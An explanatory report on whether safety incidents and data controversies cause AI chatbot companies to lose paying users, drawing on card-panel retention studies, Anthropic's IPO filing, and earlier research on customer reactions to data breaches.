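# Do safety incidents and data controversies cost AI companies their users? The evidence on consumer trust and retention

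## How an incident could cost an AI company its users, and how the loss is measured

Most users of chatbots such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) can leave whenever they like. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI companies have faced public trouble over leaks of personal data, unexpected uses of private conversations, harmful answers, deaths that families blame on a chatbot, and contracts that part of the public found objectionable. Similar things have happened in older industries, where thieves have stolen customer records from retailers and banks, and campaigners have urged people to delete Uber, Facebook and WhatsApp. In each case, one can ask how many customers left and for how long.

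Whether users leave after an incident affects how safe AI products are likely to be. If users leave careless companies, an AI company has a commercial reason to test its models and guard its data. If they mostly stay, that reason is weak, and the pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, regulators, large business customers or the company's own staff. For market pressure to work, a careless company has to lose more revenue than the precaution would have cost. The loss also has to fall on that company in particular, because if an incident puts people off chatbots in general, careful rivals also lose revenue. Executives have to expect the loss in advance for it to affect their decisions.

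### From the incident to the cancelled subscription

People go through several steps before they leave a company over an incident, and some drop out at each one. They first have to hear of the incident. They then have to think it concerns them, and an adult who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may not think that about a case involving a teenager in distress. They have to lose enough trust in the company that they intend to leave. They also need a rival that does the job about as well and looks more trustworthy, and they have to act, usually by finding the cancellation page before the next billing date. The loss lasts only if they stay away, even after the old service releases a better model.

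An invented example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Suppose a chatbot has a million paying subscribers and a serious incident makes the news.

| Step | People remaining | Share of subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribe on the day of the incident | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Hear of it | 700,000 | 70% |
| Think it concerns them | 500,000 | 50% |
| Trust the company less | 400,000 | 40% |
| Intend to leave | 120,000 | 12% |
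| Know a rival they would accept | 60,000 | 6% |
| Cancel | 30,000 | 3% |
| Are still gone six months later | 18,000 | 1.8% |

A poll taken in the week of the incident could accurately show that 40 percent of subscribers had lost trust, but six months later the company has lost 1.8 percent of them. At $20 a month, those 18,000 people paid about $4.3 million a year. If the safeguard that would have prevented the incident costs $10 million a year, the company is better off without it on subscription revenue alone, even if it knows for certain that the incident will happen. But if all 120,000 people who intended to leave had a good rival available, cancelled and stayed away, the company would lose $28.8 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs.

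Users don't all go through the same steps after an incident. Some cancel because their friends did, without a strong view of their own. Some keep using a service they trust less and leave a year later, when a rival catches up, and by then nobody connects their departure with the incident. Others never sign up, so the company loses revenue that cancellation figures don't include.

### Terms

*Retention* is the share of a group of users or subscribers who are still active or paying after a stated time. If 1,000 people subscribe in January and 850 of them are still paying in April, three-month retention is 85 percent. *Churn* is the share who leave in a stated period, here 15 percent over three months. AI subscriptions have some churn every month even without an incident, so an incident's effect depends on how much churn it adds and for how long.

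A short protest has little effect on a subscription service's yearly retention. A service with churn of 5 percent a month keeps about 54.0 percent of its subscribers after a year (0.95¹²). If an incident raises churn by a fifth, to 6 percent, for a single month, the service still keeps about 53.5 percent. If churn stays at 6 percent all year, it keeps about 48 percent.

An *uninstall* deletes an app from a device but does not close the user's account or cancel a subscription, so a person who deletes the app in anger may still pay for the service or use its website.

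*Active users* are people who use a service at least once in a day, week or month, depending on which version a company reports. Someone who used to open a chatbot thirty times a week and now opens it once is still a weekly active user. Such a drop in use is one form of *partial withdrawal*, which means staying with a service but using it less or telling it less, for example by no longer asking it about health or money. Partial withdrawal doesn't lower the user count, but it may matter a good deal to a company whose product depends on people confiding in it.

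Whether distrust leads users to leave depends partly on *switching cost*, the money, effort or lost history involved in moving to a rival. A chatbot that has stored two years of conversations and preferences is harder to leave than one that starts fresh each time. *Multihoming*, using or paying for several competing services at once, lowers this cost because a person with two chatbots on the same phone can shift most questions to the other one without cancelling anything. *Inertia*, staying subscribed only because cancelling takes attention or effort, makes users less likely to leave. A subscriber who has forgotten about the monthly charge counts the same in the retention figure as one who would be upset to lose the service.

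### What each kind of data can show

Surveys cover the early steps of the chain and are the usual way to learn whether people heard of an incident, what they thought of it and why they left. For the later steps, they measure only *stated intention*, what people say they would do after an incident. This often greatly overstates *observed behaviour*, what payment, usage or account records show they did. The wording of the question contributes to the gap. When a survey asks people whether they would stop using a service that misused their data, they give up nothing by saying yes, and the question doesn't mention the service they would lose or the trouble of replacing it.

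Market-data firms estimate app downloads and uninstalls from store rankings and from panels of phones whose owners share usage data. The estimates appear within days, so they appeal to journalists covering a boycott. They are modelled figures, though, and a percentage change can make a small number look large. If 2,000 people delete an app on an ordinary day and 6,000 delete it on the day of a controversy, uninstalls have risen by 200 percent. But if 20 million phones have the app, the additional 4,000 deletions amount to 0.02 percent of them. The estimates also leave out people who use the service in a web browser.

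Card panels are collections of anonymised bank-card transactions, and receipt panels are collections of emailed receipts from people who have agreed to share them. With either, an analyst can follow the same person over months and see, for example, that they stopped paying OpenAI in March, started paying Anthropic the same week, and resumed paying OpenAI in June. This is usually the best evidence on churn available outside the companies. However, it covers only people who pay, and panel members may differ from subscribers in general. If someone subscribed through an app store, the card record may show only the store's name. The records also do not show whether someone stopped paying because they objected to something the company did, lost a job or got the same chatbot through an employer.

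AI companies have complete records but publish little of them. A typical announcement gives one total, such as the number of weekly users, at a time the company chooses. That total combines the effects of people joining and leaving, so it doesn't show how many left. A company can also change measures between announcements, so the figures can't be compared directly.

### Growth, confounders and the comparison group

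Total user counts are especially misleading in a fast-growing market. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million weekly users normally gains 10 million a month. If an incident drives away 2 million, it ends the month with 108 million. The company can truthfully announce a record, but the loss should be measured against the 110 million users it would have had without the incident. Nobody can observe that number, so analysts have to estimate it.

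Comparing the month after an incident with the month before it does not isolate the incident's effect, because of *confounders*, which are other things that happened at the same time and could explain the change. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 had many of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue growth at 45 percent over three months, which was slow by its own standards. The explanations it lists include a period of weaker models relative to competitors, users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, an impressive new OpenAI model, "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model (meaning data storage, not customer retention), and a possible seasonal dip. In the same quarter, two federal courts ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one largely for the company and one against it. Critics could blame the slowdown on Anthropic's data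 rules or on the Pentagon dispute, depending on which they dislike, and the revenue figure alone cannot show who is right. It also cannot show how many customers left, because revenue still grew overall.

The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. For example, two invented chatbots, A and B, might each have a million subscribers when A has an incident at the start of March.

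| | February churn | March churn | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A (incident) | 5.0% | 7.0% | +2.0 points |
| Chatbot B (no incident) | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.5 points |

After the incident, churn rose by 2 percentage points at A, or 20,000 subscribers, and by 1.5 points at B, perhaps because both companies ended a student discount that month. Subtracting B's change from A's leaves half a point, or 5,000 subscribers, as the estimated effect of the incident. A before-and-after comparison of A alone would attribute all 20,000 losses to the incident.

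The method assumes that, without the incident, A's churn would have changed by as much as B's did, which statisticians call the parallel-trends assumption. A and B can start with different churn rates. No one can test the assumption directly, but it is more believable if churn at the two services moved together in the months before the incident, so analysts check for that. Even then, the assumption fails if something else happened to A alone in March, such as a price rise or a disappointing new model.

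Chatbots pose a further difficulty because users who leave one service may move to the rivals used as its comparison group. If a million users move from chatbot A to chatbot B and nothing else changes, difference-in-differences estimates a loss of two million, because it adds B's gain to A's loss. If the incident instead makes people wary of all chatbots, B loses users too, and subtracting its loss from A's understates the effect. Analysts can sometimes avoid both errors by comparing groups within one service, such as users in countries where the incident was front-page news and users in countries where the press hardly covered it.

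### What AI companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell stock to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, with a section on "risk factors" that could damage the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amended version, *S-1/A-1*, followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

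The clearest warning about reputation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, since that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports a similar concern about commercial customers and partners in a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw earlier,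 although government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic made its refusal on grounds of safety and civil liberties, and an event that repels a cautious corporate buyer may well attract some consumers, so "reputational harm" does not translate into one number for lost users.

Anthropic also disclosed how exposed it would be if customers left. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, some of it in minimum payments due regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. With costs fixed in this way, even a modest loss of revenue would reduce profit by nearly the same amount. Public hostility to the whole industry is a wider concern. Before the prospectus became public, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC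 report, based on unnamed sources, that the document would describe the public's antipathy to AI and its data centers as a "key risk factor".

Risk factors are poor evidence about what consumers do. Companies include them largely to protect themselves from later shareholder complaints, and a warning that something "could" happen gives no probability or amount. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. It is also hard to learn about consumers from Anthropic. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott says Claude has a solid base of business users but is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". OpenAI has published no equivalent list of risks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that observers now expected OpenAI's stock offering the following year.

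Incidents also cost AI companies money through regulators and courts. AsiaOne's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users. Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have sued the company, alleging that it deceived consumers about that safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also cites higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. Any of these can hurt a company even if it loses no consumer subscribers.

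## How long people keep paying for AI services

More than half of the Americans who start paying one of the big AI companies for a chatbot stop paying that company within a year. The best measurement of this ordinary turnover is in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from October.

### What the card records cover

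The four economists, from Harvard and Georgia State University, used anonymised credit and debit card records from the payments company Fiserv. The records cover 114 billion transactions by 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. Each entry gives a date, an amount and a code for the card and its holder, and the merchant description identifies payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

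These records may show only part of the spending of someone who buys groceries with one card and pays for ChatGPT with another. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that, to reduce this problem, the economists kept only the months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions. That cut the sample to 82 million consumers, who probably used the observed card for most of their spending.

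In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid at least one of the four companies, with 2.4 percent paying OpenAI and 0.5 percent paying Anthropic. People with incomes above $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as people 55 and over. Nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less. Similarly, the Bank of America Institute found from bank records that about 3 percent of the bank's households paid for AI in 2026.

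This small group provides much of the industry's income. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, down from 75 percent in 2024. The estimate for Anthropic was about 20 percent. A consumer boycott therefore threatens a much larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's.

The study leaves out people who use a free version or whose employer pays, so it would miss a free user who deletes ChatGPT in protest. Like other card panels, it may miss app-store subscriptions and can't show why anyone cancelled. As for conflicts of interest, Yao is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and both Yao and Egan sit unpaid on its advisory council. Yao says Fiserv did not direct the design, analysis or publication of the study. Fiserv has no obvious stake in which chatbot keeps its customers, so these ties matter less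 than they would in a study of card fees.

### How fast subscribers leave

Egan and colleagues put annual retention at 20 to 45 percent, depending on the company. Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026) gives the figures for the months in between. The table shows these figures and the average monthly churn they imply for each interval.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI: still paying | OpenAI: monthly churn in the interval | Anthropic: still paying | Anthropic: monthly churn in the interval |
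| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 77% | 23% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 months | 65% | 8.1% | 50% | 12.3% |
| 6 months | 55% | 5.4% | 40% | 7.2% |
| 12 months | 45% | 3.3% | 30% | 4.7% |

xAI's customers left at about the same pace as Anthropic's over the first six months. Google kept the fewest, just over 20 percent after a year. In the same card data Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 percent of their subscribers for a year, according to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*.

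Subscribers are most likely to cancel soon after they sign up. Nearly a quarter of new ChatGPT subscribers pay only once, probably because many wanted to try the paid version or needed it for a single project. Among those who stay six months, about 3 percent leave each month after that, close to the average for a streaming service that keeps 70 percent of its subscribers each year.

### From annual retention to monthly churn

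Incidents happen in a particular month, while retention figures usually cover a year, so it helps to convert annual retention to monthly churn. If a service loses the same share *c* of its subscribers every month, the share left after a year is *R* = (1 − *c*)¹², so *c* = 1 − *R*^(1/12). Annual retention of 45 percent then corresponds to churn of about 6.4 percent a month, and 20 percent corresponds to about 12.5 percent. These are averages, since subscribers leave quickly at first and more slowly later.

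Suppose one incident raises churn by 3 percentage points for one month, and another raises it by 1 point every month for a year.

| Annual retention without an incident | One month with 3 extra points of churn | 1 extra point in every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 43.6% | 39.6% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 17.4% |

If a company normally keeps 45 percent of its subscribers for a year, a one-month spike that raises churn by almost half would stand out on a chart of cancellations. After a year, though, the company would have lost only 1.4 more subscribers out of every 100 who joined. A smaller increase in churn that lasted all year would get little news coverage, but the company would lose 5.4 more subscribers out of 100. To do as much damage in one month, an incident would have to push that month's churn to about 17.8 percent, nearly three times the normal rate. Readers can therefore learn little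 about a boycott's effect from reports on its first weekend unless somebody keeps counting cancellations through the following months.

### Why other sources report more loyal customers

Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* reports much higher retention for OpenAI than the Fiserv records do. Earnest, which sells analysis of card spending, found that over 89 percent of paying ChatGPT customers still paid after three months and 74 percent after nine, compared with 65 percent and about half for OpenAI in the Fiserv records. In Earnest's data, Anthropic kept nearly 85 percent after three months.

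Part of the difference may come from counting by quarter. If Earnest counts anyone who pays at any time in the next quarter as retained, that includes a person who joins in late March and cancels in late April after two payments. Applied to Egan and colleagues' OpenAI curve, with sign-ups spread evenly over the quarter, this rule would raise three-month retention from 65 to about 71 percent, which explains only one-fourth of the gap.

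The choice of starting group matters more. Leaving out people who paid only once, on the view that they were just trying the product, removes the steepest part of the curve. Combined with quarterly counting, this brings the first figure to about 85 percent. An analyst can also start from everyone subscribed on a given day, most of whom may have been paying for months. ChatGPT subscribers past their sixth month leave at 3.3 percent a month, so 90 percent of them would remain after one quarter and 74 percent after three quarters, almost exactly Earnest's numbers. The match may be a coincidence, since the inputs are rounded, but the two sources could reflect the same behaviour if Earnest's customers were mostly long-standing ones.

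Returning customers widen the gap further, because they are included in a count of who is paying in a given quarter but not in a count of unbroken subscriptions. Earnest points to a "retention smile", a curve that bends upwards as people who had cancelled come back. The two panels also contain different people and may cover different periods. Earnest cites work by Dan McCarthy, a marketing scholar and co-founder of the analytics firm Theta, who found that people who joined ChatGPT more recently stayed longer than average. A figure for one year's customers may therefore not hold for the next year's.

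CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC, an American bank, found from its own customers' payments that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. About 2 percent of households paid for AI, and that share had risen by roughly 155 percent in a year.

An average of seven months is compatible with heavy churn. If subscribers left at a constant rate and the average completed subscription lasted seven months, about 14 percent would cancel each month and only about 16 percent would last a year. The true cancellation rate is probably lower, because PNC's average presumably includes subscriptions that were still running when the bank counted them. After growth of 155 percent, at least three in five paying households were not paying a year earlier, so the average would be short even if nobody had ever cancelled. "Stickier" describes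 a change over time, so AI subscriptions could become stickier every year and still not last as long as Netflix subscriptions.

### Model releases and the spring of 2026

Many people who leave one AI company start paying another, most often when a new model comes out. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of people who paid only its rival in the previous month and now pay the releasing company rises by around 25 percent. A month later it is still 23 percent above normal. These are relative increases. If 20 of every 1,000 Claude-only subscribers normally began paying OpenAI in a given month, a release would raise that to about 25.

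By contrast, *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, a study of worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, finds that big launches tend to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Both findings can be true, because in a fast-growing market every app can gain users while some people switch between them. Only records that follow the same person over time can show that switching. The app-store study is therefore the better guide to how many people use AI, and the card study is the better guide to whether a paying customer has changed supplier.

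The card records include February and March 2026, when campaigners called for a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In their abstract, Egan and colleagues don't attribute any switching to the boycott. They explain the market by model releases, price and similarity between services. But the number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026, one of the largest changes in the data. Kitson credits Claude 4.6, which was released in February, but the boycott could also explain the growth. The total number of paying users can't separate the two effects, because both would have brought people to Anthropic at the same time.

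The records would allow a better test because they give each consumer's age, income and region. An analyst could compare OpenAI's churn in places where the boycott was prominent with its churn elsewhere. Claude 4.6 was available in both, so the effect of its release should largely cancel out. Counting the customers who left for a company other than Anthropic, or for no AI service at all, would also help, since a new Claude model doesn't explain those departures.

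### How close the services are to one another

Egan and colleagues also fitted a structural model, a set of equations for how people choose, to the card data. The model builds on work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow and addresses why some people pay for two chatbots. They may like AI a great deal, or the two may work better together than apart. The economists separated these explanations by following the same people over time. Roughly, a lasting taste for AI appears as a steady difference between people, while the effect of one service on the value of another appears when somebody adds or drops one.

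For two services, the basic idea fits in a line:

value of both = value of A + value of B + Γ

Γ is positive if each service makes the other more useful, and negative if they do much the same job. Suppose ChatGPT is worth $30 a month to someone and Claude $28, and each costs $20. If Γ is −$25, having both is worth $33 (30 + 28 − 25) but costs $40, so the person subscribes only to ChatGPT, for a net gain of $10. If an incident then makes ChatGPT worth $3 less to this person, its net gain falls to $7, below Claude's $8, and the person switches. If Γ were only −$5, the person would pay for both services before and after the incident.

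In this invented case, a loss of trust worth $3 a month makes a customer switch if they see the two products as nearly equivalent. The estimates suggest that such customers are common. Egan and colleagues found that people differ widely in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences for a particular company, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Demand is also highly sensitive to price. In the model, a 10 percent price rise, or $2 a month on a $20 plan, cuts demand by 46 percent.

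Every subscriber faces a price rise, but an incident reduces the value of a service only for those who hear about it and care, so the 46 percent is not a forecast of what happens after a scandal. It does suggest that, for those who care, even mild concern could be enough to make a rival look like the better buy.

Multihoming, or paying for several services at once, complicates this. Egan and colleagues found that it is common but has declined as the companies' products have come to cover more of the same tasks. The attorney Jonathan Gropper, quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), says that advanced users hold several subscriptions and switch between them to use each one's strengths. People who multihome may find it easy to drop one company, and the data firm YipitData found lower six-month retention among ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude (72.5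 against 80.4 percent). But if each service does something the other can't, they may have less reason to drop one, as in the example with the small Γ.

Leaving an AI service may be about to get harder. In early 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search histories through a feature called Personal Intelligence. A subscriber who relies on those connections would lose more by leaving after a privacy incident, but the incident would also expose more of their data.

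### Subscribers who stay by default

PNC's analysts took long subscriptions as a sign that users still find the service valuable. Inertia can also keep people subscribed, and *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2024) presents a way to measure how much it matters.

One study used records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021 to examine ten big subscription services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new number to keep the service, so doing nothing that month usually ends the subscription instead of continuing it. Banks replace most cards on a schedule that has nothing to do with how much the customer likes the service. If many more people leave in the replacement month than in other months, then many of them had been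 paying for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

Einav and colleagues compared people whose payment cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they subscribed, and followed each person for 25 months. A service lost about 2 percent of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8 percent a month in the two months around a card replacement. This increase appeared at all ten services.

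The economists then fitted a model in which subscribers consider their subscription each month with probability λ. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.50, a person who no longer wants the service takes an average of two months to notice, and at 0.04, it takes 25 months. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 89 percent compared with what they would have earned if everyone had considered their subscription every month, with increases at individual services ranging from 14 to more than 200 percent.

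Some people who lapsed in the month their card was replaced may have wanted to stay but found updating their payment details annoying. When Einav and colleagues instead modeled the obstacle as the effort of cancelling, the revenue gain fell to 37 percent, which is still large. The results may not carry over fully to chatbots. The data end before ChatGPT existed, and the economists excluded services with an average subscription shorter than six months. A chatbot that someone opens every day is harder to forget than a home security contract. Still, a $20 charge is easy to overlook on a card statement, and chatbots renew automatically like the services in the study.

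### What ordinary turnover does to the evidence on incidents

When subscribers have little loyalty and a good rival is available, those angered by an incident can easily leave, so in principle consumers can punish a careless AI company. But inertia delays their response. Subscribers who no longer value or trust the service may keep paying for months before they cancel, so an analysis that covers only the weeks after an incident can miss those cancellations.

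A well-publicised incident can remind people that they have a subscription, much as a replaced payment card does. Suppose 1,000 subscribers no longer want a service, and each month a tenth of those remaining notice the charge and cancel. Normally 100 leave in the first month and about 280 are still paying after a year. If a scandal makes half of them check their statements in the first month, 500 leave that month and, at the usual rate afterwards, about 160 are still paying after a year. The scandal appears to cause 400 extra cancellations in the first month, but it accounts for only about 125 after a year, because the rest would have left by then anyway.

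Conversely, growth can raise overall churn even when customers' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a service's customers follow Anthropic's retention curve, with 4.7 percent of its 300,000 established subscribers leaving each month and 35 percent of its 30,000 new ones leaving after the first payment. Its overall churn is about 7.5 percent. If a popular release or a rival's scandal instead brings in 300,000 new subscribers in one month, overall churn the next month is almost 20 percent. It would be wrong to blame that increase on a controversy in the same month, because it comes entirely from the larger share of new subscribers.

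An incident's effect on churn is hard to isolate because releases, promotions and the mix of new and old customers can each move the rate by more than a typical incident would. Random variation is a smaller problem, since in a card panel of a million subscribers it would shift a monthly churn rate of 6.4 percent by only about 0.05 percentage points either way. An analyst can remove the effect of the customer mix by comparing subscribers who have been paying for the same length of time, such as people in their fourth month when the incident happened and people who reached their fourth month a quarter earlier. To account for releases and promotions, the analyst needs a comparison group that faced the same ones.

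## What customers did after data breaches

Data breaches provide some of the strongest evidence on how customers react when a company mishandles their data. A breach often creates a comparison group, which is hard to find for AI services. When thieves take some customers' records and miss others, both groups still see the same prices, promotions and headlines. Studies of real breaches mostly find that customers spent less, or used a service less, for a few weeks or months. The one study here that counted departures after a commercial breach found very few.

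### Spending at a retailer, a delivery app and a hotel company

In *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) used purchase records from a retailer with several sales channels to compare customers whose information was exposed in a breach with customers whose information was not. After the announcement, the exposed customers cut their spending significantly compared with the others. They also moved purchases from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels, so the retailer kept some money that might otherwise have gone to a competitor. The customers who had shopped there most cut back least.

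The retailer's records do not include purchases elsewhere, so they can't show whether customers spent the missing money at a rival or bought less. Difference-in-differences also misses any loss common to both groups. Suppose exposed customers go from spending $100 a month to $88, while the others, who read the same headlines, go from $100 to $95. The method gives a loss of $7 a month per exposed customer. That is correct if the $5 drop was seasonal, but if the headlines caused it, the breach cost the retailer $12 a month from each exposed customer and $5 from each of the others.

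*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examined a breach at an Indian food-delivery platform whose customers could pay digitally or in cash. The breach exposed names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details. Digital payments immediately fell by about 9 percent relative to cash payments, but the gap disappeared within three months. The rates at which customers joined and left changed only slightly and briefly. Customers who mostly paid digitally were less likely to quit, although they temporarily switched to cash. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

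Digital payments can fall 9 percent relative to cash without any fall in sales. If the platform had 1,000 digital and 1,000 cash orders a day and 47 of the digital orders switched to cash, it would have 953 digital and 1,047 cash orders. The ratio of digital to cash orders would be 9 percent lower, but the total would still be 2,000. Cash let worried customers protect themselves without leaving the platform. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot user is to keep using the service but share less information with it.

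The effect on a hotel company was about as short. Dominik Molitor of Fordham University used difference-in-differences to study a breach that exposed over 380 million customer records. The description fits the breach Marriott disclosed in 2018. According to a talk summary on the Stevens Institute of Technology website, the company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered, perhaps because consumers' attention to privacy is limited. Revenue is a less precise measure than purchase records because it combines victims with other guests, and the number of nights sold with their price. A guest who travels once a year and decides to avoid the chain might not affect its revenue until long after those two months.

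### A dating site for people seeking affairs

The most embarrassing breach in this literature happened at Ashley Madison, a matchmaking website for people who want an extramarital affair. Hackers announced that they had downloaded information on all its users, including their credit card details and the kind of affair they wanted. Of the breaches studied, this one should have been the most likely to drive customers away.

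The hackers took everyone's data, so there was no unaffected group to use as a comparison. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg (2024) instead compared users who had been on the dating site for a certain number of weeks when the news broke with earlier joiners at the same point in their membership, before the breach. This accounts for people's tendency to lose interest in a dating site over time, breach or no breach. They then used a statistical method called a causal forest to match individual users with similar histories. According to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), the sample was 43,000 paying male users in the United States, two-thirds of them married or otherwise attached.

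The table gives the announcement's estimated effect, in percentage points, on the share of users who did each thing at least once in the week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Users first removed the pictures that could identify them and then became less active. About 25 to 35 percent of users searched in an ordinary week, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points cut that share by roughly a tenth or a little more. The site made its money from messages, so some of the lost activity reduced its revenue. Married users reacted more strongly than single ones. Users who had kept their photos private reacted less. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that these users may have thought the private setting had protected them from the hackers.

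By the third week, photo deletion was back to about its usual level and messaging had recovered a little, but searching was still down as much as in week two. These averages only partly support Turjeman and Feinberg's view that there were hints of behavior returning to normal. The estimates end at week three, so they can't show whether searching later recovered. They also count only whether a person searched or sent a message at all, so they miss users who did so less often.

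The estimates also depended heavily on the method. With a more conventional difference-in-differences model, Turjeman and Feinberg found that searching fell by 7.4 points in the third week, more than twice their main estimate, and messaging by 6.8 points instead of 1.9. They think the larger figures are exaggerated, because several other methods gave results closer to their main estimates.

### Facebook users who learned they were victims

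Purchase and activity records show what people did but not whether they forgave the company. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. Sabherwal, one of its four authors, summarizes the study on the University of Arkansas website in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (2026).

In 2015 about 270,000 Facebook users logged into a personality quiz app, which also collected their friends' profiles, 87 million records in all. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used the data for political advertising. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018, and in April Facebook put up a page where users could check whether their data had been taken.

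Schlackl and colleagues surveyed American Facebook users just before the notifications began and again about two weeks later, after each person had checked whether they were a victim. Of the 380 people who properly completed both rounds, 104 were victims. Before adjusting for age or Facebook habits, victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale relative to non-victims', and their trust fell by 0.23. Six months later, 183 of the 380 answered again, including 52 victims. The table shows how much more victims' answers had changed than non-victims' in this smaller group.

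| Seven-point scale | After two weeks | After six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.28 | +0.36 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.29 | +0.11 |
| Sense that Facebook had broken an unwritten promise | +0.58 | +0.31 |
| Feeling violated | +0.48 | +0.10 |
| Feeling connected to others on Facebook | −0.48 | 0.00 |

None of the six-month differences is statistically significant, and trust and the intention to stay appear to have recovered. It is less clear whether the sense of a broken promise faded. With only 52 victims, the margin of error for that figure runs from about −0.16 to +0.78, so the original effect of 0.58 could have persisted in full.

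Everyone in the sample could already have read about the scandal before the first survey, so the study measures the added effect of learning that you are personally a victim. It can't show how much the scandal itself damaged Facebook. Much of the early gap in feelings of violation arose because non-victims' feelings eased by about 11 percent between the two surveys, while victims' feelings barely changed. The researchers suggest that the scandal was fading from people's minds and that the notice reminded the victims of it. The drop in intention to stay came mainly from the 27 victims who had logged into the quiz themselves. It disappeared when the researchers left them out and kept only the 77 victims whose friends had exposed them. The researchers never observed whether anyone closed an account.

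To find out why bad feelings fade, the researchers asked 653 people to imagine using a fictional social network. Some read that most of their friends were only on that network and that they had posted a lot there. Others read that their friends used several networks. Everyone read a breach notice and answered questions, then answered again 3 or 10 days later. The first group was 1.2 points more willing to stay, but its feelings of violation did not ease between the two rounds. The second group's feelings eased by a quarter of a point. Schlackl and colleagues suggest that people who are free to leave notice that they have stayed and conclude that they can't have minded very much.

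In the summary, Sabherwal attributes users' continued engagement largely to high switching costs, dependence on the platform and inertia, and warns companies not to mistake it for restored trust. The experiment is consistent with this explanation of why people stay, but the explanation accounts less well for why their anger fades, since anger faded most among those who could leave. The 1.2-point gap may also be an overestimate, because participants weren't asked about SocialNet before the breach, and people would probably want to keep a network that all their friends use even if there had been no breach.

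### Share prices and profits

Share prices give another estimate of the damage, because they fall if investors expect a breach to cost the company money. An event study measures a share's abnormal return, which is its actual return around an announcement minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 0.5 percent on the day of the announcement, the share should rise 0.6 percent. If it falls 0.9 percent instead, its abnormal return is −1.5 percent.

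Martin, Borah and Palmatier (2017), in *Data Privacy*, examined share prices after breaches affecting 414 listed companies. The breached companies lost value, and a breach at one company could also hurt its rivals, presumably because investors saw the whole industry as vulnerable. But the more severe the breach, the more it hurt the breached company and helped its rival. In severe breaches, then, the market comes close to rewarding caution, since the careless company loses and the careful one gains. However, a change in share price reflects fines, lawsuits and security spending as well as lost customers, and it shows what investors expected in the first days after the breach.

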